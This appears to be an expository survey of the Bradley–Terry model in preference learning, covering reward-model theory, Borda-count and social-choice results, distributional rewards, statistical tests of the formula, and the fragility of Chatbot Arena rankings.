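Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and assume nothing about the judges. For one prompt, let N(i, j) be how often a very large dataset has answer i chosen over answer j. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the data exactly if, and only if, each answer has a positive number h such that

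N(i, j) / N(j, i) = h_i / h_j

for every pair in the dataset. This is the earlier rule that odds multiply along a chain, applied to recorded choices.

Some datasets meet this condition because of how a developer built them. Suppose a developer takes the chosen answers from a strong language model and the rejected ones from a weak model, drawing each independently for the same prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data always fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and that each answer's score is

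r(y) = log(share of chosen answers that are y / share of rejected answers that are y)

An answer that makes up 6% of the chosen answers and 2% of the rejected ones scores ln 3, or about 1.1. The fit is perfect even though nobody compared anything, so a good fit alone does not show that judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A perfect fit is no longer guaranteed if the developer produces each chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then not independent.

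### The closest Bradley–Terry model

When no set of scores can reproduce the choices, training still has a definite target. Let p_ij be the true share of judges who prefer i to j. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of

the average of KL( p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j) ) over the compared pairs

The KL divergence here is between the true and predicted probabilities for a pair. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset. Training therefore moves toward the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choices, trading accuracy on rare pairs for accuracy on common ones.

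The researchers checked this with artificial choices that did not follow the formula but had a known closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the typical error in the scores, measured against that fit, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points when the choices followed the formula.

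The closest fit can rank answers differently from a majority vote. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A would win a direct vote against either rival with 55%, and everyone prefers B to C. But B has the highest average win rate against its two rivals, at 0.725, compared with 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C.

If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The table compares the predictions from these scores with those of a model trained on data without any comparisons between A and C.

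| Pair | People who prefer the first | Prediction, all pairs equally common | Prediction, A and C never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | Nearly 100% |

The same people with the same opinions can produce different rankings depending on which pairs they compare. When all pairs are equally common, B ranks first, although a majority prefers A to B. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, policy training with β = 0.1 would make B about 200 times as likely as A. If nobody compares A with C, A ranks first, and the same training would make A about seven times as likely as B.

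B takes the lead from A once comparisons between A and C are more than an eighth as common as those between each other pair. The developer can restore A's lead by collecting more comparisons between A and B, but that pair has to be at least 4.5 times as common as each of the others. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also criticises RLHF for depending on which comparisons the dataset contains, using the example of a population whose majority preferences form a cycle.

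The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model works on new data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on SHP, a dataset of comparisons from Reddit, was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the one trained on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF produced larger score gaps, which usually make answers easier to rank, but its pairs covered the differences between the test answers less well. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy. The datasets also differ in subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage, but the result fits the theory.

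A network can only give different scores to answers that its features distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable loss into two parts, one from features that treat different answers as identical and one from disagreements that no set of scores can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more of the disagreement. They don't make the best possible fit worse, because the network can always ignore them, but a larger network won't remove the conflict between A, B and C.

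### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the example, the Bradley–Terry scores put the answers in the same order as their average win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds much more generally. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge received. With hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. The theorem has four conditions:

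- The dataset compares every pair of answers equally often.
- The number of comparisons is unlimited.
- The model can give each answer any score, whatever scores the others have.
- The loss includes a small penalty on the squared scores, which keeps them finite.

The reason is that training stops when the upward and downward pushes on every score cancel. If we ignore the small penalty, each answer's predicted wins must then equal its actual wins:

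Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ p_ij

Both sums run over every answer j, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as one half. The left side increases with r_i, so an answer with a higher score must have more wins. The right side, divided by the number of answers, is the Borda count.

The Borda count can differ from average utility, the average benefit people get from an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of students and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 points, but the answer loses 80% of its comparisons with one that omits the grant, so the reward model learns to score the answer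 without it higher.

The Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among all the answers. A person's top answer therefore counts the same whether they like it slightly more than the rest or urgently need it. This works against the low-income students. However, the researchers warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

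The two orders agree if each person's utility for an answer equals the average plus a deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition resembles the assumption about annotators' biases that Sun and colleagues identified. It fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about one answer vary much more.

No other training method can solve this problem using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method will rank options in the wrong order for some utilities, even with unlimited data. The example with A, B and C shows why. Suppose the 55% value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, while the 45% value them at 0, 10 and 5. B then has the highest average, at 9.45, against 5.5 for A. Now suppose the 55% value B at only 1, and the 45% value B at 2 and C at 1. B's average falls to 1.45 and A's is still 5.5, yet every person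 makes the same choices as before.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 55% claim to rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates become 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C. A now comes first, which is what they wanted.

### Scoring an answer with a range

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, it produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the loss is

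−log Φ( (μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(s_chosen² + s_rejected²) )

This is Thurstone's formula, except that the spread can differ between answers. A second version assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list. A wide spread indicates that people disagree about an answer or that they judged it by different standards.

The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on both parts together without saying which standard applied to which pair. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The risk-averse models in the table used the score at the bottom 1% of an answer's range.

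| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The better risk-averse model preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the standard one, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. Nearly all of the benefit came from using the bottom of the range. Without that step, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the effect on a trained chatbot could differ.

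### When impossible outcomes gain probability

The Borda theorem covers the order of the scores but not their size. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) measured the size in a setting where the researchers knew the truth exactly. The study used a language model that predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it should not touch. The model gives a probability to each of the 12 possible outcomes of a push.

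The simulated result depended on friction, delay and a small position error, none of which were given to the model. The researchers ran all 80 combinations for each push, which gave the exact frequency of every outcome. They first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model, on these frequencies. On new layouts, its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points.

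Training then continued with comparisons. A simulated judge saw what had happened in one run and picked the closer of two described outcomes. The Bradley–Terry loss used the model's probabilities for the two outcomes as their strengths.

As a simpler case, suppose a cube ends up on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half, but never in the middle. The judge picks whichever answer is closer to where the cube ended up. "Left" beats "middle" when the cube went left and loses to it when the cube went right, so each wins half of their comparisons. The same is true of "right" and "middle", and "left" and "right" also split their comparisons evenly. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three outcomes the same strength and predicts a one-third chance that the cube ends up in the middle, although it never does.

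In the full experiment, Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 runs had produced. More comparisons did not help. Before training, Shi and colleagues had calculated that the best possible fit would put 37.9 points there, and the trained models came close to that figure. A second loss, which used the same comparisons but accounted for the judge's rule, left at most 1.4 points on those outcomes. The comparisons therefore contained the right information, but the Bradley–Terry loss did not recover it.

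The trained model still picked the most likely outcome about as often as before. But the order of the other outcomes could change, and it didn't always match the Borda count either. Most of the candidate outcomes came from the model's own predictions, which broke the theorem's condition that all pairs are equally common. The best fit then differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 cases.

The distortion mattered when the robot used the probabilities to make decisions. Shi and colleagues had it cancel any push with a predicted accident risk above 23%, a limit they had chosen for the original model. After Bradley–Terry training, the robot wrongly cancelled about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. This lowered the average value of a decision by 3.2 points compared with training on the loss function that used the judge's rule. Choosing a new limit eliminated this drop, but required the true frequencies,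 which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that had fallen off the table but was still lying on it. With these four removed, Bradley–Terry training still misplaced about 29 points more than the other loss, but the average shortfall per decision fell below one point. The results show that how often an outcome wins comparisons can be a poor guide to its probability. However, the study covers one simulated task, one small model and one truthful judge, with only two training runs in most settings, and it omits the reference model that DPO uses. The numbers also don't apply to chatbots, because judging which outcome is closer to reality differs from judging which answer is nicer to read.

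### Voting rules and their axioms

Social choice theory studies how to combine a group's preferences and judges voting rules by conditions called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues applied two of them to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

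If a Bradley–Terry model can give each answer any score and all pairs are equally common, it satisfies Pareto optimality but can fail majority consistency. In the example above, the majority on every pair supports the order A, B, C, but the scores give B, A, C.

Ge and colleagues proved that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can fail both conditions. The following example shows how.

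| Answer | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0.001 | 2.001 |

Suppose two thirds of the judges care only about accuracy and one third only about friendliness. D is slightly better than C on both, so everyone prefers D. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting weights are about 0.19 for accuracy and −0.33 for friendliness, which give D a lower score than C. Nobody dislikes friendliness, but its weight is negative because of how the judges compare A and B. Two thirds of them prefer A, which is only slightly more accurate than B and much less friendly. The small difference in accuracy can't account for the score gap, so a negative weight on friendliness makes up the rest.

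The theorem covers a wide range of losses, including the hinge loss, so replacing the logistic curve would not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, as far as a weighted sum allows, and never places an answer below one that everyone considers worse. They describe their results as theoretical and did not try to outperform existing reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on artificial and real preferences.

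*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that a more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. Pareto optimality can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with limits on its size and weights. The paper finds a more promising solution in the data. If the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and are equally large, a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, although it can still fail majority consistency. Real comparisons are nowhere near this uniform, so developers can't yet use the result as a method, but it is a reason to design datasets more carefully.

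Large groups of judges are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the axiom is violated there, an answer can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

### How much average utility a policy can lose

Axioms show that a method can fail but not how much people lose when it does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

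Their model gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Each person then follows their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring y_1 to y_2 with probability

σ(k × (u(y_1) − u(y_2)))

where a larger k means more consistent choices. Even though every individual follows the formula, the population as a whole generally does not, because an average of logistic curves is not itself logistic.

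If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers. Suppose a person picks their worst answer over their best only 1% of the time. Then k is about 4.6 and D about 2.34. The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so people with a great deal at stake influence the win rates less than their utilities would justify.

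Nash learning, in which the policy plays against a rival policy, achieves this best possible guarantee. RLHF's guarantee is weaker. Without a KL constraint, RLHF always picks the answer with the highest Borda count, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D², or about 5.5 in the example. With a KL constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially with k, and has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

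The exponential case again depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer C, which the reference policy almost never gives. The scores of A and B then depend on how often each beats C, and B can score higher than A because a tiny minority loves it. The KL constraint keeps the policy from moving to C, so it picks B, even though A has a much higher average utility.

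This example depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Developers often collect comparisons of answers from the same model they later use as the reference, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what RLHF's distortion is in that case. All their figures are worst cases, so they do not show that a typical chatbot trained with Nash learning serves people better. The concern about which answers get compared also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

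### The case for the Borda count

The Borda count is defensible as a voting rule. In the example with A, B and C, everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last, so a developer who can give only one answer might sensibly choose B. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda count has strong guarantees in ordinary elections, where it can produce any ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule favours options most people find acceptable, and suggests this may be one reason chatbots can seem like a "safe average".

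*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) considers such compromises a flaw. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red has the highest Borda count because the other two rank blue last. The paper proposes maximal lotteries, the voting rule that corresponds to Nash learning. That rule would choose blue here and A in the earlier example.

Whether to prefer the compromise or the majority's favourite is a question of values, but the Borda count's sensitivity to other options is harder to defend. With only A and B available, A wins 55% to 45%. If C is added and everyone considers it worse than B, B wins every comparison with C, which puts B first. If the language model then produces nine near-identical versions of A, and judges choose between these versions at random, A moves back ahead of B. A developer who relies on the Borda count as a fair vote therefore also needs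 to justify the list of candidates.

Another reply is that most pairs in real datasets have only one label. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies majority consistency in this case. If each pair has exactly one label and one answer beats all the others, that answer also has the most wins, so the Borda count and the majority agree. But the majority on each pair is then just one person's choice, and another judge might have chosen differently.

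### Scores for individuals

A developer can also stop combining everyone's preferences into one score. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time. Giving each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. If the model can identify the user, it can give each one the answer they prefer.

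Their reward model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each person h a separate list of weights:

r_h(y) = w_h · φ(y)

The network learns the features φ from many people's comparisons, and they are the same for everyone. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes a few comparisons. In the example with accuracy and friendliness, one group would have weights of 1 and 0, and the other 0 and 1. Both sets of weights correctly put D above C, which the single weighted sum could not do.

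The method needs comparisons from many people, with an anonymous label showing which comparisons came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of people, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each person makes. With a fixed number of comparisons, it is smallest when each one comes from a different person. In their experiments with language models, the method's advantage over a single shared reward model grew with the number of people and with how much they disagreed. When everyone agrees, the extra weights don't help and can increase the amount of data needed.

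A separate score for each student would help in the Pell Grant example, if each student gave the chatbot enough comparisons to show what they need. For a new user, the chatbot would still have to start from a score that combines other people's preferences.

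## What the model's popularity justifies in research on human preferences

Researchers can also fit the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons to study people, treating the scores as a measure of what they prefer. One argument for this is that leading developers rely on the model and their chatbots turn out well. Lambert gives this argument some support by describing the model as a useful approximation of human preferences that "often works well in RLHF".

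Whether the Bradley–Terry model's popularity justifies using it depends on the research question. Suppose a researcher has 50,000 comparisons made by nurses and wants to know what a chatbot would learn from them. Most preference training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so the researcher should use it too, even if it doesn't describe how nurses choose. Similarly, someone predicting which words a spellchecker will underline needs that spellchecker's dictionary, including its mistakes. What the chatbot learns also depends on its network and policy training, details that companies rarely publish.

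If a researcher wants to know how strongly nurses prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model's popularity among developers is weak evidence that it will measure this accurately. OpenAI's researchers carried the model over from earlier projects and reported no test of it against other preference models. Nor does the quality of the resulting chatbots show that the model is accurate, because, as Sun and colleagues argue, choosing good outputs only requires scores in the right order. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, robots learned well even from simulated judges whose choices didn't follow the model.

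### What accuracy leaves untested

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 75%, and that each pair is equally common. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts 73%, 63% and 82%, while a model with a separate probability for each pair matches all three figures. Both models give the higher probability to the same option in every pair, so both have an accuracy of 75%.

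Accuracy doesn't test the spacing of the scores either. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 predict the same winners as scores of 300, 2 and 1, although the second set implies near-certainty that the top-scored option will win.

The model can also be highly accurate even if people have no common scale. The table shows two groups of equal size whose combined choices give the percentages above.

| Pair | First group | Second group | Everyone |
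|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| B over C | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| A over C | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Half of the people always rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other half like A and C equally and B slightly less. The Bradley–Terry formula fits each half separately, though it needs extremely large score gaps to fit the first. A single model fitted to everyone puts C last, which is wrong for the second half, who like B least.

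In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers ultimately care about the policy they train. For researchers studying people, this accuracy is also a poor substitute for checking the predicted probabilities.

### A test with three answers

The rule that odds multiply along a chain gives a direct test. If 400 independent comparisons of each pair produce the percentages above, the log odds should satisfy A over B plus B over C minus A over C equals zero. Instead they give

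ln(0.80/0.20) + ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.3863 + 0.8473 − 1.0986 = 1.135

The sampling variance of each log odds is about 1/(n p(1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the observed share. The standard error of the total is therefore

√(1/64 + 1/84 + 1/75) = 0.202

The data deviate from the rule by 1.135/0.202, or about 5.6 standard errors. If the formula were correct, chance would produce a deviation this large less than once in ten million studies. Thurstone's formula fails the equivalent test by about 5.8 standard errors, so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one wouldn't help.

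With 50 comparisons per pair, the same percentages would give a failure of only about two standard errors. With one comparison per pair, as in most reward modelling datasets, the test is impossible. The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if a few people supply most of them. In one large set of chatbot votes, discussed below, the variance was about 1.7 times what independent votes would give. The same excess here would reduce the failure from 5.6 standard errors to 4.3.

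A researcher with many answers can test the Bradley–Terry model against a more flexible model on comparisons that weren't used to fit either one. The usual measure is held-out log loss, the average negative log probability of the actual choices. In the example, the Bradley–Terry model would score about 0.571 and the model with a separate probability for each pair about 0.558, where lower is better and predicting 50% for every pair gives 0.693. Held-out data matter because a more flexible model always fits its training data at least as well. With thousands of pairs, separate probabilities would mostly reflect noise. Fang and colleagues describe intermediate methods, such as matrix completion, which fill in the table of pair probabilities under other assumptions about its structure.

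Neither test shows why the formula fails. To find out, a researcher needs to know who made each choice. Running the three-answer test separately on the two groups in the table would show that each group fits the formula, so the failure comes from combining them. Asking the same people to judge some pairs again would also distinguish stable disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's answers, unless they repeat their first answer from memory.

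*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a language model's choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model imposes. In dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Sampling noise could not explain the language model's inconsistencies. But we can't tell from a language model's choices how often people are inconsistent in the same way.

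### Total reward or regret

Some of the best human evidence about what the score should measure comes from a simple driving game. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to test whether people judge a short clip of behaviour by its total reward or by its regret. Regret measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. If two vans each spend $2 on fuel, one driving towards its destination and the other away, their total rewards are equal but the second van's regret is higher.

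The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the game, in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or were not attentive enough, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

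Both models used the same logistic formula and differed only in the quantity they put into it. On held-out choices, the total-reward model had a log loss of 0.62, which means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 54%. The regret model had a log loss of 0.57, or a probability of about 57%. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. Regret therefore described these people's choices better, but the study didn't test the logistic curve itself.

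The researchers also used the choices to train policies. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more. With fewer preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. A researcher who trained on plenty of data and checked only whether the van drove well could easily miss that one model described people's choices worse than the other.

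The total-reward model has another weakness in tasks that can end early. Adding $2 to the reward for every move doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, but it turns a cost of $1 per move into a gain of $1. The best policy is then to keep driving and never arrive. The reward's arbitrary zero point can therefore reverse the goal of a longer task, though it is harmless when a chatbot gives one answer to one prompt.

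### How the question changes the answer

The same research group later tested whether they could change people's choices without changing the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, gave people the same kind of driving game and varied the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
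- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking people about immediate outcomes moved their choices towards total reward by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved choices slightly towards regret, but that change could have been due to chance. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Changing the information on screen had clearer effects. Displaying each clip's total reward made people's choices follow total reward more closely, and displaying regret moved choices towards regret. Each group had about 40 people, who weren't told to use the numbers. Training people to calculate either quantity also influenced their choices, but only the training in total reward still had a significant effect when they moved to a different game.

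Not every intervention worked as planned. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider a path's expected result, but the question significantly moved their choices towards regret instead.

People in each experiment learned the same rewards whichever question or screen they saw, so a difference in their fitted scores would not mean they valued different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating preference labels as survey measurements, which depend partly on how researchers ask. They also note that total reward and regret differ little when a language model gives a single answer, so these results don't show how much wording matters for chatbot comparisons. The issue could matter more when people judge an AI agent's work over many steps.

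### How Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot leaderboards are better for testing the formula than most reward modelling datasets, because people compare the same chatbots thousands of times. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". Sun and colleagues cite a set of 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, with more than 26,000 comparisons per chatbot on average.

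Arena first used Elo ratings and then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the votes most probable, as Zermelo did for chess players. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the other steps. Arena counts each win or loss as two games with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. After fitting the model, it rescales the scores and shifts them so that a reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, scores 1,114.

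A relative score can't show whether people find either answer acceptable. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed, 17.0% were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. The paper accounts for changes in prompts, chatbots and the website, and attributes the remaining rise in "both are bad" votes to rising standards among voters. If everyone became harder to please, the ranking of the chatbots could stay the same.

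### Does the formula fit Arena's votes?

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined win rates among selected chatbots on Arena. GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time, but the results as a whole violated total ordering and stronger forms of transitivity. These were raw shares of votes, so chance may explain some of the violations.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. For each pair, they compared the direct results with those implied by the two chatbots' records against shared opponents, which extends the three-answer test to a whole leaderboard. The Bradley–Terry formula worked well for unrelated chatbots but made related ones look too evenly matched. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, while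 their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%.

The researchers measured this with a multiplier on the predicted log odds. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. Related chatbots share many strengths and weaknesses, which cancel out in a comparison, as with the two essays earlier that differ by one spelling mistake.

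The size of the effect depends on how researchers count ties. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, the multiplier for versions of the same model fell from 1.37 to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar results but with more uncertainty.

This misfit hardly changes the leaderboard. Correcting for it moved no chatbot by more than 8 points or three places, because about 89% of votes compare unrelated chatbots. But it matters to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate between two related models to within roughly 3 percentage points. An estimate based only on votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, however many votes the researchers added.

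A more flexible model can fail to beat Bradley–Terry even when the formula is wrong, because it may be flexible in the wrong way. In the comparison with such models, those with hundreds of extra parameters barely improved on Bradley–Terry for new votes, and did worse on pairs of chatbots missing from their training data. A model with just six extra parameters, which used information about which chatbots were related, predicted new votes better, although most of that gain came from predicting ties.

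It remains unclear whether reward models have the same problem. Arena scores a chatbot across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues also examined the human judgements of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Pairs from the same policy had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not appear in the training portion by itself.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public Arena votes it used didn't identify voters, and that one person may have voted many times. Researchers therefore can't tell from these votes whether the formula fails for individuals or only for the combined votes of people with different tastes.

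### When two votes decide first place

A formula that fits well can still produce a fragile ranking. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which chatbot ranked first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes and fitted the model again. The second fit confirmed every change they reported, though the search may have missed some smaller sets of votes.

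On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the ranking. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to much weaker chatbots, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets, like labelling mistakes in reward model training, have an unusually large effect on the scores. Removing three votes changed which chatbots were in the top five.

| Data | Removed to change first place | Share of all comparisons |
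|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, and removing two random votes would almost never have this effect. The basketball result suggests that careless voters are not the main cause, since a basketball score leaves no doubt about who won. When the top two competitors are nearly tied, a few results can change their order under any reasonable scoring rule. MT-bench was more stable, probably because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, and it included only six chatbots.

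The finding is therefore a reason to distrust claims about first place, but it isn't evidence that people's choices violate the Bradley–Terry formula. Publishing a margin of error helps, although Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could also change rankings based on such margins.

Selective reporting is a separate problem. Huang and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* as evidence that large developers could test several versions privately and report only the best. If ten versions are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. More flexible statistics can't correct this bias if the other nine results are missing.

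### Ranking without the formula

A researcher can also decide what a score should mean before choosing how to estimate it. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define each score as a calculation on the true pair probabilities, whatever they are. Their method, DMLRank, offers several such calculations:

- the Borda count, or average win rate;
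- Rank Centrality, which imagines a person repeatedly switching between chatbots, usually towards the preferred one, and measures how much time they spend on each;
- a Bradley–Terry projection, which finds the scores whose gaps come closest to the log odds.

In the example where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 75%, the average win rates against the other answers are 77.5% for A, 45% for B and 27.5% for C. These averages keep their meaning even though the odds don't multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

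DMLRank trains any suitable machine learning model to predict votes from the prompt and the pair of chatbots. Using these predictions directly would carry their errors into the ranking, so the method adds a correction based on the observed votes. The correction also produces valid margins of error when the predictor is a complicated neural network. A developer can use an AI judge as the predictor without assuming that it agrees with people.

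Frauen and colleagues' method does not need the Bradley–Terry formula, but it still assumes that every pair has some chance of being compared and that, for a given prompt, whether a pair gets a vote does not depend on what that vote would be. Researchers using it must also still decide what counts as best.

### Several directions in one dataset

Another approach keeps the formula but looks for more than one kind of preference. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, took about 550,000 preference pairs labelled by people or GPT models. They subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's in each pair, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as the weights for a reward model.

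The researchers tested the first 100 directions on separate sets of preferences. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, an ordinary single score ranked 69.0% of pairs about humour correctly, while the best direction ranked 96.4% correctly. For user-friendliness the figures were 50.6% and 79.8%, but on RewardBench as a whole they were nearly equal, at 73.3% and 73.5%. A single score can therefore look adequate overall while missing a quality that some people care about.

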